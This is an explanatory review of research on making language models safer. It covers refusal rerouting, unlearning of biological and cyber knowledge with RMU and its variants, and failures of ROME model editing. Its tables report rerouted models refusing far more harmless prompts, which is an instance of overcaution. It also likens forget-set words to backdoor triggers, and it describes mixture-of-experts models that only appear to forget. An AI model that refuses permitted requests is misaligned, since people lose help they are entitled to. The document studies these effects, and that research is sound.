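Lu and colleagues give the broadest comparison of model families. They rerouted four chat models and measured refusals on four collections of harmless prompts (XSTest, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest). The table below gives the average across these collections and scores for knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). They did not measure fluency, so the last column uses MT-Bench scores from models that Yousefpour and colleagues rerouted separately. MT-Bench grades the whole answer, so it is only a rough guide to fluency. Each cell gives the score before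 and after rerouting.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9% → 35% | 68.3 → 67.7 | 79.1 → 78.5 | 59.2 → 59.8 | 7.84 → 7.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 12% → 46% | 60.0 → 59.9 | 45.3 → 46.6 | 34.8 → 33.5 | 7.72 → 7.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% → 31% | 74.3 → 74.2 | 80.7 → 80.4 | 81.7 → 81.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5% → 48% | 80.1 → 79.6 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 79.9 → 82.9 | – |

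Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed in any of the models. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 3-point gain in the larger Qwen model means it solved five more problems. Rerouting therefore also did little damage to Qwen's performance on standard benchmarks.

Refusals also rose on the other models, by too much to be sampling error. But the families can't be ranked by the size of the rise, because one Qwen model had the smallest rise and the other had the largest. The two Qwen models therefore differed more from each other than Llama did from Mistral.

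Lu and colleagues also retuned the method for each model. They used the same kind of shifting weights as Zou's team but changed how fast the weights shift. Their formula and the number of training steps determine the final weights in this table.

| Model | α | Adapter rank | Final weight on harmful text | Final weight on retained text | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 180 × 16 |
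| Mistral 7B | 5 | 16 | 2 | 3 | 180 × 16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 32 | 7 | 3 | 180 × 16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 32 | 7 | 3 | 360 × 8 |

For the Llama and Mistral models, training ended with more weight on preserving ordinary text than on disrupting harmful text. For the Qwen models, disruption still had more than twice the weight of preservation. A difference between Llama and Qwen could therefore come from these settings, the models themselves, or both.

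The two Qwen models had more similar settings. They were trained on the same number of examples and ended with the same weights, but the larger model went through twice as many updates. The researchers also applied the penalties at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40, and only the 14-billion-parameter model is deep enough to have all four. So its larger size is only one possible reason its refusals rose more.

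### How much comes from the training data?

The original recipe does less damage than the figures in the first table suggest. Lu and colleagues wanted to protect models in long conversations, so they added harmful answers from multi-turn conversations to the harmful set. They also trained versions of three models without this addition.

| Model | Before rerouting | Original type of harmful data | With the added data |
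|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 17% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 24% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 12% | 31% |

*Average share of harmless prompts refused, over the same four collections.*

In all three models, the added data accounts for more than half of the total rise in refusals. The third penalty and the borderline prompts then reversed much of that rise. Average refusals fell to 15 percent in Llama 3, 20 percent in Mistral and 12 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. In the larger Qwen model, they fell from 48 to 8 percent. Lu and colleagues also had to retune the number of borderline examples for each model. Using a search on validation data, they chose 500 for Llama 3, 200 for Mistral, 100 for the smaller Qwen model and 50 for the larger one.

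The Llama 3 version without the added data refused 14 percent of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 38.5 percent in the independent check of the published model. Different prompt samples, ways of judging refusals, and training settings may explain part of this gap. The two versions were trained with different target layers and numbers of steps.

### Reasoning models

Lu and colleagues also tried rerouting on two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. DeepSeek made them by training a Llama and a Qwen model on the output of its reasoning model, R1.

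The cost appeared low at first. The average refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 2 to 4 percent in the Llama-based model and from 2 to 6 percent in the Qwen-based one. On AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the Llama-based model solved one fewer problem and the Qwen-based model solved two fewer. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, their scores fell by 3 and 2 points, respectively. Differences this small could be noise.

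But rerouting had hardly worked. Compliance with plain harmful requests fell only from 55 to 53 percent in the Llama-based model and from 60 to 58 percent in the Qwen-based one. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may organise their representations differently. Alternatively, the settings may have been too weak for these models. In either case, the limited damage is weak evidence of how much damage effective rerouting would do to them.

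With the third penalty and the borderline prompts, compliance with harmful requests fell much further, to 13 and 21 percent, and the AIME scores did not change. The average AIME answer became 15 percent shorter in the Llama-based model but 17 percent longer in the Qwen-based one, so a model's reasoning can change even when its score does not. The published refusal rates for this version are identical for the two models on all four tests, which may be a copying error, so they need checking.

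### Related methods on Gemma, Qwen and Pythia

Yousefpour and colleagues tested a close relative of rerouting, called representation bending, on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 14B. Its loss is

L = ½‖Δ_safe‖ − 0.5‖Δ_harm‖ − 0.1 · S + 0.3 · KL

Δ_safe and Δ_harm are the changes in activations on safe and harmful text. Training keeps Δ_safe small and makes Δ_harm large. S is the average cosine similarity between activations on different harmful prompts. Raising it gives the model one consistent way to respond, such as a refusal, instead of a different kind of nonsense each time. The KL term keeps next-token probabilities on safe text close to the original model's.

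| Model | XSTest: harmless prompts answered | WildJailbreak: harmless prompts answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% → 70% | 99% → 83% | 58.0 → 58.1 | 7.35 → 7.37 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87% → 82% | 100% → 99.6% | 79.6 → 78.9 | 8.71 → 9.14 |

Gemma became more reluctant to answer harmless prompts, while Qwen changed much less. Neither lost more than a point on MMLU. The Gemma model is one-seventh the size of the Qwen model, so the difference may not come from the model family.

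The researchers retuned only the learning rate and the number of steps for these two models. They kept the loss weights and the target layers, which start at layer 20 for harmful text. Layer 20 is about three-quarters of the way through Gemma's 26 layers but less than halfway through Qwen's 48. They had chosen these settings through a wide search on Mistral and Llama 3, and they warn that results are sometimes sensitive to the loss weights. For example, Llama 3 refused more harmless prompts without the KL term. They also warn that the method can still produce gibberish.

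In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used rerouting to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons in a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the architecture of Pythia, an older research family. They applied penalties at every fifth layer from 5 to 30. This had minor effects on general abilities, as measured by tests including LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, and MMLU without its biology-related topics. The model had no chat training, so these results don't show how rerouting would affect refusals in a Pythia-style assistant.

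Rerouting impaired models' ability both to recall information about biological threats and to use it when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave models questions on the subject together with a passage that contained the answer. Models that had never seen such material in training could still answer from the passage, but did much worse after rerouting. This was intended, but if rerouting also covered harmless biology, a student could lose the model's help with reading a paper as well as its knowledge of the subject.

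## Why does unlearning by misdirection spare some models and damage others?

Unlearning by misdirection pushes the activations of harmful text toward one random vector with a fixed length, whereas rerouting does not specify where they should end up. Activation lengths differ greatly between models and layers, so a length that has no effect on one model can seriously damage another. Factors other than length also matter. One model collapsed under a version of the method that ignores length, and mixture-of-experts models may lose ability for a different reason.

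Li, Pan and colleagues introduced the best-known version, RMU, in 2024, along with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that has forgotten the subject should score about 25 percent. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, summarize early results in which WMDP scores fell almost to chance while general ability barely changed. They found this much harder to achieve on Llama 3.

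### The RMU objective

RMU fine-tunes a model to minimise

L = average of ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · average of ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is a text from the forget set and x_r is a text from the retain set. The activation at the chosen layer is h in the model being trained and h₀ in a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The target's length is set by c, and the retain weight α sets how strongly training limits changes to the activations on ordinary text.

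Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. They set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200, used Wikipedia text as the retain set, and trained only the chosen layer and the two before it. When they chose layer 7, accuracy fell from 63.7 to 28.8 percent on the WMDP biology questions and from 43.5 to 28.8 percent on the cybersecurity questions. MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1 to 56.8 percent.

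If training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same vector for every token of a forget-set text, so they can no longer distinguish one question from another. Dang and colleagues found that the unlearned model gave lower scores to the tokens it chose, a sign of low confidence. It may then answer wrongly or write nonsense. Raising c made Zephyr forget more but also lowered its MMLU score significantly.

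### Why a fixed length fails

Dang and colleagues fixed c at 6.5 and tried RMU at every layer of Zephyr from 3 to 31. It worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at later ones. In the early layers, the activations of forget-set texts started shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and did not change in length.

The formula alone does not explain this, because training could in principle shorten an activation as well as lengthen it. One possible reason is that training changes only three layers, while what earlier layers added remains in the residual stream. Adding a long vector may be easier than cancelling those earlier contributions.

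The retain penalty may also contribute to the difference. Suppose typical activations have a length of 4 in model A and 40 in model B, and the random target is perpendicular to them. By Pythagoras, the forget penalty starts at 4² + 6.5² = 58 in model A and 40² + 6.5² = 1,642 in model B. If training then shifts the activations of ordinary text by 5 percent of their length, the retain penalty is 1,200 × 0.2² = 48 in model A and 1,200 × 2² = 4,800 in model B.

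| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual activation length | 4 | 40 |
| Forget penalty at the start, c = 6.5 | 58 | 1,642 |
| Retain penalty for a 5 percent shift | 48 | 4,800 |
| Forget penalty at the start, target 5 times the usual length | 416 | 41,600 |

In model A, the two penalties are about equal. In model B, the retain penalty is almost three times the forget penalty, so the same settings protect the model much more strongly and make forgetting harder. A developer could raise c to 200 for model B, but in model A that value would be 50 times the usual length of an activation.

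Dang and colleagues propose Adaptive RMU, which replaces c with β‖h₀(x_f)‖, a multiple of the length of the original model's activation on the same text. With β = 5, the target has length 20 in model A and 200 in model B. Both penalties are then exactly 100 times larger in model B, so their balance is the same in both models. The larger total matters little because the optimiser Dang and colleagues used rescales its steps.

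In Zephyr's layers 11 to 31, the adaptive version lowered biology accuracy by 15.6 points more than fixed-length RMU did, and cybersecurity accuracy by 9.6 points more. It was less useful at layer 7, where the fixed length already worked. There, the adaptive version lowered biology accuracy further, to 23.7 percent, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy further, to 55.0 percent. Developers still have to choose β by trial and error.

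### The same settings in Llama, Yi and Mistral

If differences in length caused all the damage, adaptive RMU should damage every model about equally. Dang and colleagues also ran it with β = 5 on three other models, at each of 29 layers. The table below includes only the layers where unlearning succeeded, meaning accuracy fell to 30 percent or less in both biology and cybersecurity.

| Model | Layers where unlearning succeeded | MMLU before | MMLU after, best layer | MMLU after, worst layer |
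|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3 of 29 | 62.0 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| Yi 6B | 10 of 29 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 of 29 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 35.1 |

Llama 3 lost little general knowledge at any of these layers, but unlearning succeeded at few of them. At layers 10 to 13, for example, it still answered more than 62 percent of the biology questions correctly, down from 71 percent. In Mistral, unlearning succeeded at three times as many layers, but a poor choice of layer could erase most of the model's general knowledge. At the best layer for each model, general knowledge fell by only 1.3 to 3 points. The choice of layer therefore mattered more than the model family.

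Results also varied sharply between neighbouring layers. Unlearning succeeded in Yi at layers 7 and 9, but at layer 8 it lowered biology accuracy by only 1.5 points. Mistral's MMLU score was 35.1 percent after training at layer 11 and 54.5 percent after training at layer 12. The tables have only one score per layer, so an unlucky random vector or training run may explain part of the pattern, but a good result at one layer does not show that the next layer is safe.

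### Few settings work

Kolbeinsson and colleagues searched for RMU settings on Llama 3 8B by varying the layer, the number of training batches (100 to 300) and the retain weight (1 to 10,000). Most combinations either left the model unaffected or significantly harmed its general ability. They settled on layer 3, 250 batches and a retain weight of 1,000.

They then looked for settings for Yi 1.5 9B Chat and found none that worked, although a wider search might have succeeded. Li's team had already applied RMU to a Yi model, and adaptive RMU worked at ten layers of Yi 6B, so the failure does not extend to the whole Yi family. But models in the same family can differ in size and training, as these do, and a method that works on one may not work on another.

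Compressing a model first can make unlearning harder too. Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined RMU with two methods of storing Llama 3's weights in 4 bits, GPTQ and AWQ. With GPTQ, unlearning worked better when done before compression, and the order changed WMDP accuracy by 18 points, but with AWQ the order hardly mattered. RMU settings tuned on a full-precision model may therefore not suit a compressed copy.

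If length were the only problem, one could ignore it and train on direction alone. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried this by replacing both distances in the RMU objective with cosines:

L = [1 − cos(h(x_f), u)] + α · [1 − cos(h(x_r), h₀(x_r))]

The length c has no effect here because a cosine does not depend on length. The researchers also let a reinforcement-learning procedure adjust α during training, because they had found the best value varied substantially between models and datasets. In their related experiments on toxic language, the final values of α ranged from 0.41 for Olmo 3 to 78 for Mistral.

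Each model's score is a measure of forgetting multiplied by a measure of retained ability. Retained ability is (MMLU accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, so a model that only guesses scores zero. A model with 62 percent accuracy on MMLU can score at most 0.49, even if it forgets everything dangerous.

| Model | Original | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
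| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

A score of zero means that MMLU accuracy fell to guessing level or barely above it. The cosine version scored zero on Llama but was the best method on the other three models. A mismatch between c and the activation length cannot explain Llama's collapse, but the procedure for adjusting α might. It favours values that lower the total loss, and reducing the weight of a penalty lowers the loss even if the model gets worse.

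Adaptive RMU destroyed Mistral's general ability in this comparison, although Dang and colleagues had found several layers where Mistral lost only 2 to 4 points. Together, these results suggest that the settings caused the failure, not something about Mistral itself. RMU and adaptive RMU achieved almost nothing on Qwen and Olmo, where neither method raised scores by more than 0.01.

### Mixture-of-experts models

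In a mixture-of-experts model, the sub-networks, called experts, take the place of each feed-forward part. For each token, a router gives every expert a score, keeps the K highest, and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is

h′ = u + Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(u)

where u now stands for the token's incoming activation, Eᵢ is expert i and gᵢ is its score. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, picks 6 of 64 experts in this way. It also has shared experts, which process every token.

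Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, tested four unlearning methods on this model and on Qwen1.5-MoE. The methods were RMU; gradient ascent, which trains the model to give forget-set text a lower probability; gradient difference, which adds a retain term; and negative preference optimisation, a more controlled form of gradient ascent. Most results were much worse than those for two ordinary models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. The table gives MMLU accuracy after each method removed WMDP knowledge, first without their remedy and then with it.

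| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE (59.8 before) | DeepSeek-V2-Lite (55.5 before) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 35.6, with remedy 53.5 | 45.4, with remedy 54.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 33.9, with remedy 50.1 | 31.5, with remedy 51.0 |
| Gradient difference | 29.7, with remedy 53.0 | 39.3, with remedy 49.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 46.1, with remedy 54.7 | 47.0, with remedy 47.9 |

Standard RMU lowered Qwen's score by 24 points and DeepSeek's by 10. When RMU targeted facts about celebrities instead, Qwen's score fell by 36 points, to chance, while DeepSeek's fell by only 4. The damage therefore depends on the subject being unlearned as well as the model.

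Zhuang and colleagues trace these losses to the router. Text on a narrow subject uses few experts. In DeepSeek, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer handled most tokens from the WMDP forget set. Unlearning should change only these target experts if they hold the unwanted knowledge, but during training the model increasingly sent forget-set tokens to other experts.

Suppose that expert 12 handles most tokens about viruses and expert 40 handles those about cooking. An early training step changes the activations of virus texts slightly, and the router starts sending some of their tokens to expert 40. The forget loss falls because expert 40 contains little information about viruses. The next steps then train expert 40 to produce useless output for these tokens, which can make it worse at processing recipes. Expert 12 now receives fewer virus tokens, so it keeps much of its information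 about viruses even though the model appears to have forgotten it.

Freezing the routers doesn't prevent this. A router selects experts based on the activation it receives, and training an expert in an earlier layer changes that activation. With gradient ascent, both models lost more than 20 points on MMLU whether Zhuang and colleagues trained only the experts, only the routers or both.

The remedy, SEUF, confines the damage to one expert. It runs at least 100,000 tokens of forget-set text through the model, averages the router's score for each expert, and selects the expert with the highest average. It then trains only that expert and its router, so training changes only 0.06 percent of the model's parameters. An extra penalty, ‖g − a‖², keeps the router choosing this expert, where g is the list of router scores and a is 1 for the selected expert and 0 for all others.

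The results in the table show that this works, but they don't fully confirm the explanation. The measurements of router shifts come from gradient ascent, so the same mechanism is only a likely explanation for RMU. The router penalty also seems to matter little. On DeepSeek, with gradient ascent and the celebrity facts, removing it lowered MMLU accuracy from 54.9 to 54.4 percent. Most of the benefit may come from changing only one expert. Changing three experts in different layers cut DeepSeek's MMLU accuracy to 28.5 percent in a test on WMDP.

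A test with randomly chosen experts also gave mixed results. Applying RMU to a random expert in Qwen left accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions at 35 percent, compared with 25 percent for the selected expert, so the choice of expert mattered. In DeepSeek, accuracy was 27 percent with a random expert and 29 percent with the selected one. Targeting the selected expert preserved more of DeepSeek's general ability, but the cybersecurity knowledge was evidently not confined to that expert. All of these results come from single runs.

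The length of the target may have added to the damage from RMU. The original settings did not make either model forget, so Zhuang and colleagues raised c to 3,000 for Qwen and 30,000 for DeepSeek, versus 6.5 for Zephyr. Without the lengths of the models' activations, we can't tell how large these targets were relative to them. But the three other methods have no c and still caused large losses in at least one of the two models, so an excessive c cannot be the only cause.

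Li's team included Mixtral, a larger mixture-of-experts model with 8 experts per layer, in its first tests of RMU. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the Mixtral test needed ad hoc adjustments. They lacked the computing power to retrain all of Mixtral's parameters, so they tested only methods that needed less computation, all with gradient ascent. With their remedy, WMDP accuracy fell from 52 to 26 percent and MMLU from 69 to 64 percent. Low-rank adapters on all layers made the model forget as much but reduced MMLU to 26 percent. Because these tests used gradient ascent, they do not show how much standard RMU would damage Mixtral.

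### When wanted and unwanted knowledge overlap

As with rerouting, harmless text is hard to protect if its activations resemble those of the unwanted text. A paper on cell biology, for example, shares many words and ideas with papers on dangerous viruses.

Dang and colleagues tested this by replacing Wikipedia with harmless texts on biology and cybersecurity as Zephyr's retain set. Adaptive RMU then changed almost nothing at most layers. At layers 6 and 10 it removed the dangerous knowledge, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58 to about 30 percent. When the retain texts are this similar to the forget texts, the two penalties push the same activations in opposite directions, and the result depends on which penalty has the stronger effect.

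Unlearning broad subjects causes similar damage. Making Zephyr forget economics, law and physics at layer 5 lowered its accuracy on all three to between 23 and 29 percent, but also lowered its accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects from 59 to 39 percent. The retain set was Wikipedia text, and preserving general text did not protect other school and university subjects.

A newer remedy tries to change only the parts of an activation that matter for the unwanted subject. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, compare the average activations on forget and retain texts, dimension by dimension. One of their formulas gives each dimension the weight

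log(1 + v_f / v_r)

where v_f and v_r are its average values on the two kinds of text (the full formula adds a tiny constant to v_r to avoid division by zero). A dimension with values of 3 and 1 gets a weight of 1.39, while one with equal values gets 0.69. After rescaling the weights, they multiply each by a random sign and a common strength to build the target vector. Dimensions that are mostly active on forget-set text therefore get the longest targets.

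Chen and colleagues tested this only on Zephyr. With Wikipedia as the retain set, the new method scored 57.1 percent on MMLU and averaged 27.2 percent on WMDP, compared with 56.9 and 28.4 percent for RMU and 55.0 and 26.0 percent for adaptive RMU. The gain over RMU is too small to justify switching methods. They report a clearer advantage when 20 to 30 percent of the content overlaps, where the older methods collapsed. That advantage would be more useful in practice, but it needs testing on a model that isn't based on Mistral.

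### A forget-set word in an ordinary question

A model can score well on MMLU and still be damaged in another way. Training links the words in the forget set to the random target, so even one of these words can disrupt an answer on another subject. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP forget set. A question about the capital of Australia, for example, might then offer Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and SARS-CoV-2, which should make it easier.

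Accuracy on these questions was 19 percent lower in Zephyr after RMU than in the original model, and 30 percent lower after adaptive RMU. The weakness is not specific to misdirection, since six methods that train the model's outputs instead of its activations reduced accuracy by an average of 43 percent. Increasing c or β made the problem worse, so a setting that improves forgetting may also make the model more fragile.

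Dang and colleagues compare the forget-set word to a backdoor trigger, a hidden signal that makes a model misbehave. On this view, RMU trains the model to produce a useless activation wherever certain words appear, rather than erasing the knowledge.

Their remedy adds a small random vector to the frozen model's activations on retain-set text at each training step. The model being trained must then match a slightly varying target, which makes it less sensitive to small disturbances, including those caused by a forget-set word. This recovered 34 percent of the lost accuracy for RMU and 82 percent for adaptive RMU. On eight other tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning, the noise usually changed scores by less than 1 point. Too much noise lowered accuracy on the altered questions again.

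They also derive an approximate probability that the remedy cancels the word's effect on the model's loss:

P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan( √(η/ν) / (1 + r) )

Here η is the variance of the disturbance that the word causes, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r measures how much more sensitive the loss is to small changes when the word is present (r = 1 means no difference). If η equals ν and r is 1, P is about 0.35. P cannot exceed 0.5, so the experiments are a better reason to use the method than this guarantee. The figures above are for Zephyr, but Dang and colleagues also ran experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

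### The direction of the target can change other traits

RMU's target is random because its only purpose is to make the unwanted knowledge unusable. But a target can also point toward a trait, as a steering vector does. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a target changes the model's behaviour on ordinary requests. They trained a simple classifier to separate the activations of true and false answers and used its weights as a truthfulness direction, v. For forget-set text, they set the target to h₀ + c·v, the original activation plus a push toward truthfulness, and they kept the retain penalty the same.

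Both models lost the dangerous knowledge and gave more truthful answers to unrelated questions. The table shows their accuracy on MMLU and on a version of TruthfulQA with one correct option per question.

| Model | TruthfulQA: original | Random target | Truthfulness target | MMLU: original | Random target | Truthfulness target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
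| Mistral 7B | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 | 59.6 | 53.6 | 53.0 |

They had built the direction from half of TruthfulQA's questions, so part of the gain may be specific to that test. But they found an even larger effect with a direction for positive sentiment. The share of negative film reviews labelled positive rose from 13 to 45 percent in Zephyr and from 4 to 33 percent in Mistral. With a random target, the shares were only 17 and 6 percent.

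Random targets have little effect on such traits because two unrelated directions are almost always close to right angles in thousands of dimensions. By Dang and colleagues' formula, a vector drawn evenly from all directions in 4,096 dimensions has less than a one in 100 million chance of a cosine above 0.1 with any given trait, so an unlucky draw is unlikely to explain a large change in truthfulness. A developer who deliberately chooses a meaningful target, such as one for refusal, should expect the trait to appear outside the forget set and test for it. The truthfulness and sentiment results cover only Zephyr and Mistral, which share a base model, so they are weak evidence of how strongly other families would react.

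## What has model editing taught about damage that locality tests miss?

Model editing changes one fact at a time, so it usually does much less damage than unlearning, which makes a whole subject unusable. But in 2024, researchers found that a single edit could leave a model unable to write a coherent sentence yet still able to pass the usual test for side effects. They traced most of these failures to how the editing software handled the first word of a prompt. The damage from hundreds of edits in a row is harder to explain.

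### How ROME changes a fact

Much of this research uses ROME, short for rank-one model editing. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), after looking for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name until the model could no longer answer reliably. They then restored parts of the original computation one at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring the feed-forward parts of the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention.

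A feed-forward part contains two weight matrices. The first produces an intermediate vector k, which Meng and colleagues call the key. The second, W, turns the key into the output v = Wk, which they call the value. On their account, the key identifies the subject and the value encodes the information the model has stored about it.

To edit a fact, ROME first computes the subject's key k\*, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty that keeps the model's idea of what kind of thing the subject is. Finally, it changes W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. This problem has an exact solution:

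Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) · (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ( (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* )

Here C summarises the keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix.

Multiplying the new matrix by some other key k shows what happens to other words. The output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) · s, where

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ( (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* )

The value of s is 1 for the edited subject, so the model gets the full change, and close to 0 for a key that overlaps little with k\*. The denominator sets the size of the change for every word that passes through the layer, so an error in it affects much more than the edited fact.

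### How locality is scored

Suppose an edit makes a model give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The locality test uses prompts about nearby subjects, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is". The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the model still assigns a higher probability to French, the true answer, than to English, the new one.

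Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts, with about ten neighbourhood prompts per fact to test locality. Their editing method, ROME, lowered the score on these prompts only from 78 to 75 percent in GPT-2 XL and from 83 to 79 percent in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

An older test, ZsRE, includes one question per edit that is unrelated to the edited fact. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2 percent of these questions correctly before editing and between 23.2 and 24.9 percent after editing with each of seven methods. Meng and colleagues warn that this test is not sensitive to damage, because edits are most likely to have side effects on related subjects.

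Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning, and found the ROME texts somewhat less fluent. The automatic fluency score, which falls when a text repeats itself, was almost the same for both methods, which suggests that it missed something the volunteers noticed.

### One edit can break a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied ROME to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, making each CounterFact edit on a fresh copy of the model. The table compares two edits of GPT-2 XL. PIQA is a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

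| | No edit | "Motion" is a product of Microsoft, not Apple | Vanderbilt University is in Toronto, not Nashville |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | – | 1 (perfect) | 0 (failed) |
| Perplexity | 68.4 | 6,275 | 68.4 |
| PIQA accuracy | 70.8% | 54.6% | 70.8% |

The first edit passed the locality test even though it ruined the model, while the second failed even though it left the model sound. A locality test checks only short completions for a few questions, so it can miss a loss of ability everywhere else. The ruined model also scored higher on whether its generated text matched reference texts (69, compared with 44 for the sound model).

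Such cases are rare. Perplexity rose above 1,000 after 77 of the 21,919 edits in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2. Even if all 77 edits in GPT-2 XL had failed the locality test, the average locality score would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. Someone making a single edit needs to know whether that edit will damage the model, which the average doesn't show.

### Perplexity as a cheap warning sign

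Running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long, so Yang and colleagues measured perplexity instead. They collected 10,000 English sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and found that samples of 50 or 1,000 were enough for this purpose.

To check that perplexity tracks ability, they used various editors to produce 23 versions of each model, with perplexities from the original level up to about 50,000. They then ran each version on tests such as PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Versions with higher perplexity tended to score lower on every test, and the rank correlations were all statistically significant. The worst single edit of each model lowered accuracy to between 51 and 53 percent on PIQA and to zero or almost zero on LAMBADA.

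The perplexity threshold of 1,000 catches only ruined models. In a later experiment by the same researchers, 107 consecutive ordinary edits with another editor, MEMIT, raised Llama 2's perplexity only from 37 to 100, but its accuracy on a set of open-ended factual questions fell from 19 to 1 percent. A rise from the model's starting perplexity is therefore a more useful warning sign than a fixed threshold.

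### Why the first word mattered

In almost all the edits that broke GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the subject was a single word at the very start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by". The same team found out why in a second paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024). They split ROME's update into its numerator and denominator and compared the edits that caused collapse with 1,000 normal ones.

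| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerator, normal edits | 79.9 | 88.7 | 16.5 |
| Numerator, collapse | 168.6 | 140.3 | 4.6 |
| Denominator, normal edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Denominator, collapse | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

*Average size of each part of the update.*

In GPT-2 XL, the denominator falls from 9.60 to 0.04, which alone makes the update 240 times larger. The numerator also roughly doubles, but this has a much smaller effect.

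The denominator should contain the same key twice. The published code instead combined k̄, the key averaged over random preceding texts, with kᵘ, the key for the subject with nothing before it, so the denominator was (C⁻¹k̄)ᵀkᵘ. This hardly matters for most subjects, because the two keys are similar. But if the subject is the first token, kᵘ is very different from k̄ and the denominator is close to zero.

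By the formula for s, when the denominator is 240 times too small, an unrelated word whose key would normally receive 1 percent of the change receives 2.4 times the full change intended for the edited subject. The same happens to every similar word in every later prompt. The model can still give the edited fact correctly, because kᵘ is the key it uses when the subject opens the prompt.

Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by using k̄ throughout. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity among the collapse cases fell from about 26,000 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69. The corrected code also prevented collapse in GPT-J and Llama 2.

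Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did not collapse on the edits that broke the two older models. Their tokenizers put a special start token before every input, so the subject of an edit is never the first token. When Yang and colleagues removed the start token, all three models collapsed too. The newer families' apparent robustness therefore came from that token.

It is less clear why the first token has such an unusual key. One possible reason is that it cannot draw on any earlier token. In T5's encoder, where each token can also draw on later ones, first tokens look normal. Position also plays some part. Giving the first token the position code of the second cut the average perplexity of collapsed GPT-2 XL models from about 20,000 to 1,400, but it did not help GPT-J or Llama 2 without its start token. First tokens also often carry massive activations, a few values far larger than the rest,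 which may be related.

The explanation does not cover the 21 edits that broke Llama 2 with its start token in place. The subjects of these edits end in a full stop, as in "Joe Garagiola Sr.", and the same edits did not harm GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral or Llama 3. The denominator was tiny here too, and the corrected code prevented the collapse. Yang and colleagues did not investigate why a full stop has this effect.

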